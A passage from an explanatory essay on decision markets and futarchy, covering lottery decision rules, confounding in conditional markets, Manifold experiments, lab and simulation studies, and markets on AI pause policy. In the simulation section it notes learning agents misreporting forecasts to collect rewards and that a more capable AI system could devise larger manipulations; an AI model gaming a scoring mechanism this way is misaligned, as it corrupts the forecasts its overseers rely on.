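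The decision maker can make the chance as small as it likes, but a smaller chance means larger payments. Suppose the energy market opened at 50% for both options and closed at the honest prices of 1/3 and 2/5. If the company chooses solar and solar makes a loss, traders have improved the score by 28 cents. The company owes them $5.56 if solar had a 5% chance of being chosen, and $278 if it had a 0.1% chance. Chen and colleagues show that if the chance has no minimum above zero, the largest possible payment has no upper limit.

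If the closing prices are right, the company's expected bill is 7.6 cents whatever lottery it uses. Chen and colleagues therefore advise a decision maker who cares only about expected results to give each inferior option the smallest chance the budget allows and the best option the rest. The company would give solar a 5.6% chance with a budget of $5 and a 0.56% chance with $50. Wang (2020), in *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules*, describes an insurance scheme that passes the risk of a large bill to a third party.

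A harder problem is that people may not believe the lottery will be followed. Chen and colleagues give the example of a manager hiring one of two software developers, and admit that hiring the slower one at random is "simply not credible behavior". After an unwelcome draw, the manager will want to draw again, and traders will expect this.

Hudson makes the same objection and adds that a human decision maker may not know the exact probabilities to divide by. Even a small error can make lying more profitable than honesty, as a subtler lie in the energy example shows. The trader can report wind's chance as just under 1/3 rather than zero, which is enough to put solar ahead and costs her less than a cent. If the company really takes the worse-priced option 5% of the time, she still expects more from honesty (22.2 cents) than from the lie (21.3 cents). But if she suspects that the company will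 ignore one unwelcome draw in ten, so that the real chance is 4.5%, she expects 20.0 cents from honesty and 21.5 cents from the lie.

Hudson's method of scoring two experts against each other can reduce the problem. If both experts know the true chances, the decision maker can limit its lottery to options it would be willing to take and still give both a strict incentive to be honest about those options. It would never have to risk an option that everybody agrees is catastrophic. The weak point is again the assumption that both experts know the same things.

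### Asking for a recommendation

Some methods use no lottery. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists several, including proxies for the real outcome and payments that compensate experts for giving up the option they prefer. Chen and colleagues examine the simpler method of asking one expert what to do and giving her a share of the proceeds.

The energy company could promise an expert 1% of its profit. She would then recommend whichever investment she expected to be more profitable, and the company could always follow her advice. If the company also wants a forecast, it can pay her by the asymmetric rule, which in effect sells her shares in success.

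Chen and colleagues prove that a payment rule of this kind exists if and only if a convex function can represent the decision maker's preferences over uncertain results. Anyone who wants the highest expected value meets this condition. An official fails it if she thinks drawing lots between two towns for a new hospital is fairer than choosing either one, because she prefers the lottery to both of its possible results.

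The company gives up most of the information that a market would provide. It learns nothing reliable about solar, so it can't tell whether the choice was close, or what to do if wind becomes impossible. It also can't learn everything about wind. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that an expert can have a strict reason to be honest only about the expected value of the option she recommends. A government that wanted to minimise deaths might learn that the expected number of deaths from AI accidents under a law was 1,000. But it couldn't reward the expert for revealing whether this meant about 1,000 deaths for certain or a 0.1% chance of a million, because any reward for accuracy about such details would draw her towards predictable options, just as symmetric scores do.

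A decision maker must also be able to state what it values and measure it afterwards. A company can use profit, but a government choosing an AI policy would have to assign numerical values to lives, growth and liberty before it could sell shares in the result. Hudson adds that the method can fail if the outcome changes what the decision maker wants or prevents it from reporting honestly what happened. Both are possible if the decision concerns powerful AI systems.

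Finally, the method works best with one expert, but a market is meant to combine the knowledge of many. Chen and colleagues leave open how to combine advice from several experts and divide the credit among them. Oesterheld and Conitzer find that, in general, a scheme that gives every expert a strict incentive to be honest must pay even those whose information turns out to be worthless. They suggest paying each expert according to what the decision maker would have paid in advance for her information. But the decision maker would then have to judge beforehand whose information is valuable, whereas traders in a market judge the value of their own information when they decide how much to bet.

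## Experiments and the dispute over markets that decide

A government could avoid the drawbacks of a lottery if promising to follow the prices were enough to remove the confounding. *Decision Selection Bias* recommends letting the market decide, arguing that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision uses information that the prices don't reflect.

In June 2025, dynomight argued that this doesn't work. Traders know different things, and someone who bids today doesn't know what later bids will reveal. That information will affect which option wins, and it is also evidence of how well that option will do. Other traders' knowledge can therefore be a confounder even if nobody outside the market influences the decision.

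### The bent coin

dynomight's first example is a bent coin that a trader thinks has a 40% chance of landing heads. She would pay 40 cents for a contract that pays $1 on heads. Now suppose the seller will first scan the coin with a laser and simulate millions of flips. He will flip it only if heads turns out to have at least an even chance, and otherwise he will refund her. The contract is now worth at least 50 cents. If she thinks the coin's true chance of heads is equally likely to be 20% or 60%, it is worth 60 cents, because the scan cancels every bet on the worse kind of coin.

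A market can replace the scanner, though it works less well. Suppose the organiser flips the coin only if the contract closes above 50 cents, which happens 80% of the time with the better kind of coin and 20% with the worse kind (invented figures). Then 80% of the coins he flips are the better kind, so the contract is worth 52 cents to a trader who still believes the chance of heads is 40%.

This would do little harm if it raised every price equally, but dynomight's next example shows that it can change the ranking. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. The organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher price and refund all bets on the other. A is slightly better, but a trader who expects others to find out which way B lands should pay more for B. If B always lands heads,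 the other traders will bid it up and she will win. If it always lands tails, they will bid it down and she will get her money back.

### No payout formula

dynomight also proved that no change to the payouts can fix this if the organiser refunds every bet when the price closes below a fixed line. The payout may depend in any way on what the trader paid, on the closing price and on the result.

For example, two traders agree that a coin's price has a 50% chance of closing above the line, and that the coin will then have a 70% chance of landing heads. If the price doesn't close above the line, one trader thinks heads has a 10% chance and the other thinks 40%, so their overall estimates are 40% and 55%. But both get refunds in that case, so any payout formula gives them the same expected payout. They will therefore pay the same price, and nobody can tell from it which of them is trading.

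As in Othman and Sandholm's theorem, the cause is that nobody observes the result of an option that isn't taken. The theorem does not cover lotteries that give every option a chance, and it shows only that a price can fail to reveal a trader's overall estimate. One reader objected that a decision maker needs only the right ranking, and that a second market, on the rival option, would supply the missing comparison. dynomight answered with the two-coin example, in which there are two markets and the ranking is still wrong.

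### Two coins on Manifold

A Manifold user, Bolton Bailey, ran the two-coin market. Twenty-four hours before the close, he would reveal what coin B was. He would then flip the coin with the higher price and cancel the other market. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, a 2025 article from the site's newsletter, traders quickly pushed coin B to about 90%. Another user opened derivative markets on both coins to try to correct the prices, but the gap remained.

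The traders were right to bid so high. Someone who bought B at 59 cents had a 59% chance of gaining 41 cents and otherwise got a refund, so she couldn't lose. Let U be the fair price of B before the announcement. If B always lands heads, the contract will pay $1. If it always lands tails, the organiser will refund U. Therefore

U = 0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × U,

and U = 1. A contract on a coin with a 59% chance of heads is worth a full dollar.

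Hanson later analysed this market with a decision tree that allows for mistakes. If traders have a chance α of putting the wrong coin ahead even after the announcement, the price is

U = 0.59(1 − α) / [0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α].

A 10% chance of a mistake puts B's price at 93 cents, and a 14% chance puts it at the 90 cents seen on Manifold. Traders may also have stopped at 90 cents because the last few cents weren't worth tying up their points. B stays above A's 60 cents as long as the chance of a mistake is below 49%, so the market only has to be slightly better than a coin toss at using the announcement.

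After Bailey revealed what B was, prices moved to match, and dynomight acknowledged that by the close the prices reflected causal effects. The false ranking lasted until the final day but did not affect the choice.

The newsletter compares the experiment to gerrymandering, a real flaw in elections that nobody considers fatal to them. It objects that the market depended on three artificial features: traders knew the exact odds, they knew that the truth about one option would come out before the market closed, and the price alone decided. Exact odds aren't essential, since the price of B rises whenever traders expect to learn much more about B than about A. This could happen in AI policy if a government were choosing between a familiar reporting rule and a new kind of safeguard whose test results were due before the vote. Letting a council make the final choice wouldn't help much either if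 its members had promised to follow the prices. If they departed from the prices one time in ten, B would still be worth 93 cents.

### A market that might close first

dynomight then changed the rules so that the wrong price could last until the decision. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. On a 1, he closes the market and flips the leading coin. On a 2, he reveals what B is. On any other number he does nothing. The close and the revelation are equally likely to come first.

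If the close comes first, B is worth 59 cents. If the revelation comes first, B is worth what it was worth in Bailey's market, which is $1 with a 59% chance and a refund with a 41% chance. So

U = 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × (0.59 + 0.41U) = 0.59 + 0.205U,

which gives a price of about 74 cents. A trades at 60 cents. If the market closes before the revelation, the organiser flips B, although every trader knows that A is better.

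The mistake lowers the chance of success by only one percentage point here, but the loss could be much larger. A's price does not depend on what anybody learns about B, so if A landed heads 73% of the time, B would still lead at 74 cents. The market would then choose a coin whose chance of success is 14 points lower than A's.

This example bears on an objection from one of dynomight's readers, who argued that refunds inflate only the prices of options that are unlikely to win. The reader imagined a market choosing a cancer treatment, where amputating the left leg is a terrible idea unless certain scans show something unusual. Before the scans, a trader can safely buy the amputation contract, because the market will probably reject amputation and refund her. But she would sell if the price rose enough that the market might choose amputation without the scans. Likewise, a trader who accidentally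 pushed the bent coin's price from 40 to 51 cents just before the close should not take the high price as evidence that somebody had studied the coin.

dynomight agreed that a trader who knew she was last would have no later information to allow for (leaving aside the manipulation that Othman and Sandholm described), but worried that everybody would then wait until the last moment. The objection fits Bailey's market. It fails when the closing time is random, because B leads throughout and its buyers know that they are keeping it there. At 74 cents they lose an average of 15 cents if the market closes first, and make an average of 15 cents if the revelation comes first.

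### Hanson's reply

Hanson agrees that the price of B is badly biased in both versions and that acting on it naively would be a mistake. He disputes how much this matters, because in both versions new information arrives between the price and the decision, which he thinks organisers can usually avoid. *Decision Selection Bias* suggests announcing the decision time and also paying more for information just before the period in which the organiser measures the prices, so that little new information appears during it.

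When nobody knows the best time to decide, Hanson would make waiting an option. Just before each possible decision time, the organiser opens a market with three options: flip A now, flip B now, or wait. No information can arrive between these prices and the decision, so A is worth 60 cents and B is worth 59. If delay doesn't reduce the payoff and the truth about B will eventually come out, waiting gives a 59% chance of certain success with B and a 41% chance of falling back on A. Waiting is therefore worth 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60, or about 84 cents, so it correctly has the highest price.

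The same method would correct the prices in the pause example. Before anybody knows whether the warning sign will appear, a contract on catastrophe would trade at 5.6% for pausing now and 9.2% for ruling out a pause. Waiting, and pausing only if the sign appears, would give 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 4%, or 7.2%. All three figures are interventional probabilities.

But this works only if somebody acts on the prices immediately. If a legislature takes three months to pass a bill, new information can arrive in the meantime, and its members will use it whatever they promised. The organiser would also have to keep running new markets, each on the small differences between acting now and acting slightly later. Earlier evidence on thin markets suggests that their prices would often be too inaccurate to measure such differences.

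### Confounders made by traders

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that traders' shared beliefs can be a confounder without any secret like coin B's. If traders think markets approve things like the bronze bull only in good times, they will price the approval market as if times will be good. That makes approval more likely when traders are optimistic, which confirms the belief. The essay calls such a belief a superstition and argues that it would last because it saves traders money. A trader with bad news about the economy can put all her money into the rejection market, whereas without the superstition she would have to bet in the approval market too, and one of the two bets would earn nothing.

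However, the essay's mathematical model assumes the link between approval and good times and doesn't derive it from traders' behaviour. A rich trader might break the link just before the market closes. Suppose she expects welfare of 1.0 without the statue and 0.9 with it, while approval contracts trade at 0.9 and rejection contracts at 0.8. She can buy rejection contracts until their price just passes 0.9. The market then rejects the statue because of her money rather than bad news, so her contracts are worth 1.0 on average. The link is more likely to last if no trader is rich enough to do this, or if others quickly bid approval back up.

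The essay's evidence from a real company is weak. In the mid-2000s, Ford ran internal markets on whether customers would like a proposed feature if the company tested it in market research. The features that traders rated below the opening price never reached the required level of customer interest, yet their prices stayed well above zero. A possible explanation in the essay is that traders thought Ford would test a feature only if it had some merit. But Ford later told the economists who studied these markets that it had never shown some of the features to customers. The contracts on those features may have been unwound instead of settling at zero. If so, part of the apparent optimism is an error in the data.

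### Evidential decision theory

Several critics describe the problem in terms of the philosophical dispute between evidential and causal decision theory. In evidential decision theory, the best option is the one with the best expected result given that one chooses it, which for conditional markets means comparing values of P(Y | A). In causal decision theory, the best option is the one that would bring about the best expected result, which means comparing values of P(Y | do(A)).

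*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* credits Caspar Oesterheld, later a co-author of *Decision Scoring Rules*, with pointing out in 2017 that futarchy follows evidential decision theory. His example was Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor has already filled or left empty a closed box. It put in $1 million if it predicted that the chooser would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that she would also take a second box, which always contains $1,000. Evidential decision theory recommends taking one box, because people who do so usually get the $1 million. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because her choice can't change what is already in the closed box.

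Suppose a market makes the choice in Newcomb's problem and the predictor is right 99% of the time. Traders will expect $990,000 given one box and $11,000 given two, so the market chooses one box. They don't have to believe in evidential decision theory, because anyone who bids according to causal decision theory loses money to those who bid the average payoff that follows each choice.

*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) concluded that anyone who accepts causal decision theory has to reject such prices as a guide. A supporter of evidential decision theory may see nothing wrong with them in Newcomb's problem. The philosopher David Lewis complained in 1981 that evidential decision theory recommends "managing the news", or choosing an act because it would be a welcome sign. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree with his complaint but think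 that Newcomb's problem doesn't support it, since some rival theories also recommend taking one box.

Most of the errors in markets on AI policy don't depend on which decision theory is right. In the pause example, a government that has seen the warning sign should pause under both theories. The market makes pausing look harmful because its prices were set before the sign appeared, and no decision theory justifies ignoring what the government has learned since. A market follows evidential decision theory exactly only if its prices reflect everything the decision maker knows.

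The theories can still disagree if a choice is evidence of something nobody can observe. Suppose two governments use similar markets to decide on a pause, so that each has a 90% chance of doing what the other does. The risk of catastrophe is 5% if both pause, 8% if one does and 10% if neither does. The correct prices in either country are 5.3% given a pause and 9.8% given no pause. If the other government is equally likely to pause or not, and one country's decision has no influence on it, the interventional probabilities are 6.5% and 9.0%. The prices differ by 4.5 percentage points, and a supporter of evidential decision theory would count all of that as a benefit of pausing, although the pause causes a reduction of only 2.5 points.

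*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that policy is a causal matter whatever one thinks about Newcomb's problem, because countries that adopt policies with good effects will do better than countries that adopt policies associated with good conditions. When dynomight pressed Hanson on whether prices converge to interventional probabilities, Hanson answered that they converge to whichever version of "X if A" wins the most bets, and that decision makers want this version. The umbrella market is a counterexample if the commuter looks at the weather. His answer is more plausible if the prices are up to date and nothing else affects the choice.

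### Rock, paper, scissors

Soon after the coin market, a Manifold user called Tumbles played rock-paper-scissors against a market. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* describes the rules. Before trading began in each round, Tumbles sent his move to a trusted third person and posted an encoded copy so that he couldn't change it later. Traders then bet on the three options, and whichever had the highest price at 4:20 p.m. became the market's move. The organiser cancelled bets on the other two. Bets on the chosen move stayed open and paid out if the market won the best-of-seven series.

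Tumbles could also trade, except in the last 12 hours of each round, so he could try to mislead the other traders. The market still won 4 to 3.

According to the newsletter, the match wasn't a meaningful test, and the market would indeed have had a 50% chance of winning the series if both sides had played at random. The match does show that a group can use a market to make decisions for several rounds with an informed opponent taking part. It provides little evidence about confounding, because it had no scheduled announcement like the one about coin B.

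### A laboratory test

A controlled experiment can compare prices with the correct probabilities. ElKashef (2023) ran one with 96 participants at the University of Auckland, reported in *An Experimental Analysis of Information Aggregation in Decision Markets*. In the main stage, groups of four traded contracts on the colours of two urns, each equally likely to be red or blue. A red urn held eight red balls and two blue ones, and a blue urn held eight blue balls and two red ones. Before trading, two members of the group each saw one ball from the first urn, and the other two each saw one from the second. All four then had a minute to trade.

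ElKashef compared three arrangements. In the first, the experimenters opened both urns, so the group traded in two ordinary prediction markets. In the second, they opened only the urn with the higher price for red. In the third, they opened that urn with 75% probability and the other with 25% probability, and divided each urn's payouts by its probability of being opened. The table gives the average closing price of red.

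| Balls drawn from the urn | Correct chance of red | Both urns opened | Higher-priced urn opened | Urn opened by lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two blue | 6% | 19% | 36% | 29% |
| One of each | 50% | 50% | 63% | 55% |
| Two red | 94% | 82% | 75% | 74% |
| Average error, all draws | | 20 points | 25 points | 22 points |

Prices followed the participants' information in every arrangement, but they were least accurate when the higher price determined the choice. Their error was then five points larger than in ordinary markets, a statistically significant difference. The error under the lottery fell between these two and did not differ significantly from either. The result is less certain than it looks because the analysis treats the 128 markets in each arrangement as independent observations, although the same 32 people produced them.

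The distortion was largest for urns that had produced two blue balls, where using the price to make the decision almost doubled the price of red. dynomight's argument predicts a similar effect. A participant who has seen a blue ball should give red a 20% chance, but the experimenters are more likely to open the urn if the other informed participant saw a red ball. If, for illustration, they opened it 70% of the time in that case and 30% of the time when both balls were blue, red would have a 29% chance when they opened the urn. She should therefore pay more than 20 cents until the other participant's trades reveal what he saw.

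ElKashef suggests another explanation, that participants avoided buying blue because doing so made the experimenters less likely to open the urn. This mattered more than it would in a true conditional market, because contracts on an unopened urn were worthless rather than refunded. The experiment therefore supports the claim that basing a decision on prices can distort them, but it can't show how much of the distortion comes from selection.

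Complexity also reduced accuracy. Participants who traded only in ordinary markets had an average error of 14 points in an earlier stage with one urn and 20 points with two. Adding an urn and enlarging the group from two people to four raised the error about as much as letting the price decide. In an earlier experiment by Forsell, which ElKashef summarises, decision markets were less accurate than prediction markets under both fixed and random decision rules, and the rule made no significant difference. A method that is correct in theory may bring little benefit if traders find it hard to understand.

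### Simulated traders

Simulations avoid this difficulty because software agents can play thousands of rounds. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, agents drew balls from two urns and took turns reporting the probability that each urn was red. They learned by trial and error which reports earned the most. When the system chose the higher-rated urn 90% of the time and the other urn 10% of the time, and divided each payment by the probability of choosing that urn, the final reports became almost exactly correct. Groups of up to 15 agents with one ball each did as well as a single agent that saw all the balls.

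When the system always took the higher-rated urn, three agents settled into a different pattern, in which the first overstated the chance of red for both urns and the later agents corrected it. The final reports were still accurate and the choices about as good, but the first agent collected most of the reward.

Its strategy was a version of the bent-coin argument. Suppose each of two urns is equally likely to be red or blue. Two-thirds of the balls in a red urn are red, compared with one-third in a blue urn. Later agents will draw one ball from each urn, and the system will then take the urn that looks more likely to be red, or toss a coin if they look equally likely. The system has a 75% chance of taking an urn that produced a red ball, so the chosen urn has a 58% chance of being red. The first agent is paid only for its report on the chosen urn, so it does best by reporting 58% for both,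 although it believes that each has a 50% chance of being red.

As on Manifold, the early forecasts were biased and the final ones were accurate. But the simulated agents always reported in the same order, and all of them reported before the system chose, so the simulations did not test dynomight's harder case, in which the market may close before the choice is made. The simulations may also understate the risk of manipulation. The lone agents that learned to understate a rival urn did so only after drawing a red ball. Understating it after a blue ball would also have been profitable, but only if the understatement was much larger, and an agent that learns by making small changes to its reports loses money on every smaller understatement it tries first. A human trader, or a more capable AI system, could work out the larger understatement in advance.

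## Randomized resolution in practice and its cost for AI policy

If a government tosses a coin to decide whether to pause AI training, it is equally likely to pause with or without a warning sign. The pause is therefore not evidence of danger, and the price conditional on it reflects only the existing risk and the effect of pausing. But few governments would make such a decision this way, so most lottery designs try to use chance as rarely as possible.

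### What the coin changes

In the pause example, a warning sign appears in 20% of worlds. If a coin flip decides whether to pause, 10% of worlds have both a sign and a pause, and 40% have a pause without a sign. The sign therefore appears in 20% of the worlds with a pause, and also in 20% of the worlds without one. When the government decided for itself, the sign appeared in 71% of the worlds with a pause and 12% of the worlds without one.

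With equal shares, the correct prices equal the interventional probabilities of a catastrophe, which are 5.6% given a pause and 9.2% given no pause. A trader who still paid the old price of 14.9 cents for the pause contract would lose an average of 9.3 cents each time the trade was not voided.

The coin removes the influence of unknown as well as known confounders, because nothing that affects the outcome affects how the coin lands. dynomight applies this to the bets on banned commenters. If Scott Alexander read appeals picked at random, rather than those an assistant thought promising, his reading one would not be evidence that it was good. The drawback, as dynomight admits, is that people will forecast the result of a randomized trial only if somebody is really going to run one.

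### Designs for a lottery

In a 2006 article that he quotes in *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson imagined a decision maker who commits to rolling two dice. If both show one, a 1-in-36 chance, a coin flip determines whether the policy changes. Otherwise, the decision maker chooses as usual. The useful prices are those conditional on a double one and on the coin's result.

dynomight's version uses a 20-sided die. On a roll of 1 to 19, everybody gets their money back and the decision maker does as he likes, which can include following the prices. On a 20, the bets stand and a coin decides. Under either design, the pause prices would be 5.6% and 9.2%, although the government would still make at least 95% of its decisions itself.

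Another of dynomight's designs also lets bets stand on ordinary decisions. Alexander reads every appeal whose price closes above 25%. For each of the others, he rolls a ten-sided die to give it a one-in-ten chance of being read, and he multiplies the bets on those he reads by ten. Suppose an appeal trades at 30% and a trader thinks 20% is right. With plain refunds, she makes nothing if other traders come to agree with her, because the price falls below 25% and her bet is refunded. With the larger bets, she expects the same profit wherever the price closes. Multiplying by ten is the division by probability that Chen and colleagues proved correct, and it requires knowing the exact probability that an appeal will be read. If Alexander also read a few low-priced appeals because friends recommended them, ten would be the wrong multiplier.

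The essay *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* (EDT is evidential decision theory), from the forum LessWrong, limits the lottery to 0.1% of decisions. Few professional traders would spend an hour on a market that settles so rarely, so the organiser multiplies the reward by 1,000. Someone who would normally subsidise a market with $10,000 offers $10 million instead, and gets it back 999 times in 1,000. An insurer could take on the risk for slightly more than $10,000.

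One reader suggested doing without the insurer by running 1,000 markets on different questions and cancelling all but one, chosen at random. The $10 million would go to the market that settles, and traders could pledge the same money in all 1,000, since they can lose it only once. In 2022, dynomight had proposed something similar for expensive medical and social experiments. A funder would open markets on a hundred proposed trials, pay for a random 5% of them, refund the bets on the rest, and use the market prices to choose another 10% to fund.

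Another reader tested the LessWrong scheme on Newcomb's problem. If the predictor can't foresee the lottery, it fills the closed box according to what the chooser ordinarily does. The box then holds the same amount whichever way the lottery goes, so the chooser gains by taking both boxes, as causal decision theory recommends. The predictor therefore leaves the closed box empty, and the price of finding $1 million falls to zero in both markets. But if the predictor can foresee the lottery, the prices are 100% for one box and 0% for two, which again favors taking one box. A policy lottery also has to be unpredictable. If a laboratory learned of a pause a month early, it could hurry its riskiest training runs, and the prices would include the effects of the rush.

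Hanson's most recent, narrower suggestion is that a futarchy randomly reject 5% of the proposals it would otherwise accept. He thinks cancelling some changes at random does much less harm than making changes that nobody wanted.

### Which bets should stand

A reader asked Hanson whether the bets would have to be conditional on the random decision. The pause example shows that they would. The table gives the correct prices of a catastrophe under five arrangements.

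| Who decides | Which bets stand | Given a pause | Given no pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | All | 14.9% | 7.0% |
| Coin 5% of the time, otherwise government | All | 13.4% | 7.1% |
| Coin 5% of the time, otherwise government | Only those the coin decided | 5.6% | 9.2% |
| Government, but a lottery cancels 5% of its pauses | All | 14.9% | 7.1% |
| Government, but a lottery cancels 5% of its pauses | Only those where the government had chosen to pause | 14.9% | 22.6% |

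In the second and fourth rows, ordinary decisions far outnumber the random ones, so the pause still looks harmful. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* makes this criticism of small lotteries in general. In its model, making 5% of decisions by coin flip weakens the link between the choice and the state of the world by only 5%. If all bets stood in the pause example, the government would have to make almost half its decisions by coin flip before the prices ranked the two options correctly.

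The LessWrong essay gives a more hopeful view of everyday randomness, arguing that prices already reflect some of the causal difference between options because people and institutions sometimes ignore markets. It estimates that when Donald Trump announced tariffs, markets reacted perhaps 10% as much as they would have if traders had expected the tariffs to last. But an official who ignores the prices usually has a reason, and that reason may be a confounder. The table also suggests that even true randomness would have to be common to help much.

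### What each pair of prices is good for

The full lottery compares pausing with not pausing across all worlds. The resulting estimate, a cut of 3.6 points, would suit negotiators drafting a treaty that starts a pause on a fixed date regardless of the evidence at that time.

Random rejection covers only worlds in which the government has decided to pause, where a pause cuts the risk by 7.7 points. In the other worlds, a pause would cut the risk by only 2.9 points, from 7.0% to 4.1%. A legislature could use the 7.7-point figure to decide whether to take away the government's power to pause, but negotiators who used it for their treaty would overstate the benefit by a factor of two.

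A government that has just seen the warning sign would need a market that opened after the sign appeared, so neither pair is right for it.

The pause example also reverses Hanson's reasoning about cost. Cancelling a planned pause raises the risk of catastrophe by 7.7 points, while imposing an unplanned one lowers it by 2.9 at some economic cost. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* objects that the line between adopting and rejecting a policy is a convention. Rejecting a stimulus package in a crisis, for example, amounts to adopting a bold policy of letting firms fail. Likewise, cancelling a pause by lottery amounts to adopting a policy of continued training.

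### The cost of settling rarely

Suppose a catastrophe contract trades at 20 cents and a trader knows that 25 cents is right. If her bet is certain to stand, 1,000 contracts cost her $200 and earn her $50 on average. If it stands only 1% of the time, she has to buy 100,000 contracts for $20,000 to expect the same $50. (If a coin then chooses between two options, the bets on each stand half as often, and she needs twice as many.)

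The standard deviation of her profit is also ten times larger. Instead of winning $800 or losing $200, she gets her money back 99 times in 100, and otherwise wins $80,000 or loses $20,000. A cautious trader would therefore want more than 100 times the reward.

Her money also earns nothing while she waits for the lottery. At 4% interest, $20,000 would earn $67 in a month, more than she expects to make from the trade, but only about $2 in a day. A lottery market should therefore be open only briefly, with the draw held as soon as it closes.

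Insurance would cover only the organiser's subsidy, and traders would still have to find their own stakes. Several readers of the LessWrong essay also doubted its estimate that an insurer would charge only about $10 on top of the expected payout of $10,000. At 4% interest, setting aside $10 million costs about $1,100 a day. The author replied that an insurer with many clients needn't set aside the full sum for each. That is true of a very large insurer, but one with 1,000 clients would have a 26% chance of owing two or more payouts in the same round, with premiums that cover only one. It would need reserves and would charge for them.

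Pledging the same money in 1,000 markets would help traders who know something about most of the questions. It would do little for a specialist who has useful knowledge of only three, because all three bets would be refunded in 997 of every 1,000 rounds.

A rare lottery may also let rich traders buy influence. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* describes a hypothetical contest for a government contract between Pork, Inc. and a smaller but better rival. The organiser refunds all bets 99% of the time, and officials then pick the firm with the higher price in 80% of cases. The other 1% of the time, a coin flip determines the winner, so Pork's bets on itself stand only 0.5% of the time. If the contract is worth $1 million to Pork, having the higher price is worth $792,000 on average. Pork could therefore lose about $158 million whenever its bets stand and still break even on average.

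Pork's expected loss would also be $792,000, which traders who bet against it could expect to make between them, so the $158 million is less of a problem than it sounds. The LessWrong author gives a similar answer to a reader worried about manipulation. But those traders would need to put up enormous sums in a market that almost never settles. A thin market on an AI law is unlikely to attract them, and a laboratory hoping to avoid a pause could have far more than $1 million at stake.

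Traders with no stake in the policy choice earn nothing by predicting how officials will use the prices, because officials use them only after the organiser has refunded the bets. The essay about Pork also claims that traders will allow for this use, which would bring the confounding back, but it is wrong about these neutral traders.

### Securities that pay more

Wenlong Wang and Thomas Pfeiffer show in *Securities Based Decision Markets* how to run a lottery market without refunds or huge stakes. Traders buy securities that pay only if the decision maker chooses a particular option and a particular outcome follows. The payout is $1 divided by the probability of choosing that option.

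A security pays $100 if a pause is followed by a catastrophe. If a pause has a 1% chance, a trader who thinks the chance of a catastrophe given a pause is 25% values the security at 0.01 × 0.25 × $100, or 25 cents. The price is still a forecast for the worlds with a pause, but at 20 cents each, the trader can now buy 1,000 securities for $200 and expect the same $50 profit that previously required $20,000 in stakes. However, she loses her $200 in 399 cases out of 400.

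A trader who buys securities can never lose more than she paid, which matters if traders are anonymous. Under a scoring rule with enlarged payments, a trader who made a bad forecast could owe a hundred times the ordinary loss, and the organiser would have to collect it. With securities, the organiser carries the risk. If it sells 1,000 securities for a total of $200, it may owe $100,000. Wang and Pfeiffer point out that nobody can put a limit on this loss in advance, because traders may buy any number of securities on one option.

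They suggest two ways to move the risk elsewhere. Traders can sell securities to the organiser instead of buying them, so that the organiser knows its maximum loss in advance and the traders take on the debts. Outside insurers can also short bundles that contain one security for every outcome of an option. In the example, a bundle costs $1 and pays $100 if the government pauses, whether or not there is a catastrophe. Trading in bundles doesn't affect the forecast, so an insurer has to trust the lottery but doesn't need an opinion about AI.

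### Keeping the promise

A government that has seen a warning sign may refuse to carry on when the coin flip comes up "no pause". Suppose a coin flip decides every time, but the government overrides half of the "no pause" results that follow a sign, and the organiser refunds the bets in those cases. The price given a pause is still 5.6%. The price given no pause drops from 9.2% to 6.9%, because the refunds exclude some of the most dangerous worlds, so the apparent benefit of pausing shrinks from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3. If the government always overrides such results, the price given no pause is 4%, and pausing looks harmful again.

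The organiser could instead settle bets by how the coin landed, whatever the government did next. If the government overrides the coin half the time, the price for a "no pause" result is 8.2%. This price correctly forecasts what follows from the coin's result, but it understates how much pausing helps.

A government could build trust by following lottery results on minor questions first, but traders might reasonably doubt that it would do the same if it foresaw a catastrophe.

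Most markets on AI policy are also run by outsiders, who can't commit policymakers to deciding at random. One reader of the LessWrong essay gave the example of wanting to know what would happen if Apple sued him, when he had no way to make Apple randomize its decision. Similarly, a forecasting site can't make Congress choose a policy at random, and Congress can't randomize China's choices. A government could randomize whether it proposes a treaty, but that would show the effect of proposing one, which may differ from the effect of having one.

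### Markets on self-experiments

A few small markets have used a real lottery. In *Using Prediction Platforms to Select Quantified Self Experiments*, the blogger niplav planned more than ten markets on Manifold, each about a possible experiment on himself. Each experiment takes over two months, so he couldn't run them all. He planned to run two, the one that looked best to him after trading and one picked at random, and to cancel the markets on the others.

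In one market, *By How Much Does Vitamin D₃ Improve Meditative Absorption*, traders bet on the size of the effect in standard deviations. On each of 50 mornings, the experimenter would take either the vitamin or a sugar pill without knowing which. Traders gave a 41% chance to a small benefit of up to 0.2 and a 39% chance to a negative effect. The experimenter found a negative effect. The market was tiny, displaying a total of 710 units of play money.

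The random pick gave every experiment some chance of going ahead, so any forecast could be tested. But the rules didn't increase the payouts for experiments that could run only if picked at random. A promising experiment was much more likely to run than an unpromising one, and traders who expected others to discover how well it would do had the same reason to overpay as they did for dynomight's bent coin. The scheme shows that a lottery is easy to honor when the worst result is two wasted months, but one result can't show whether the prices were accurate.

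### Alexander's bets on later prices

In his January 2026 column *Mantic Monday*, Scott Alexander proposed a way to avoid the lottery. He uses the example of a market on economic growth after the 2028 US presidential election. In this example, there is a 25% chance that somebody strikes oil before the election, which would help both the economy and the Republicans' chances of winning. Growth is 3 points higher under the Democrats whether or not there is oil.

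| | Chance | Republicans win | Growth under Democrats | Growth under Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No oil | 75% | 50% | 5% | 2% |
| Oil | 25% | 90% | 10% | 7% |

Ordinary conditional markets would forecast growth of 5.3% given a Democratic win and 3.9% given a Republican one, a gap of 1.4 points, which is less than half the true effect. Alexander would open a second pair of markets, in which people bet today on what the first pair's prices will be the day before the election. By then everybody will know about the oil, so the first pair will differ by 3 points either way. The second pair should therefore trade at 6.25% and 3.25%, also 3 points apart.

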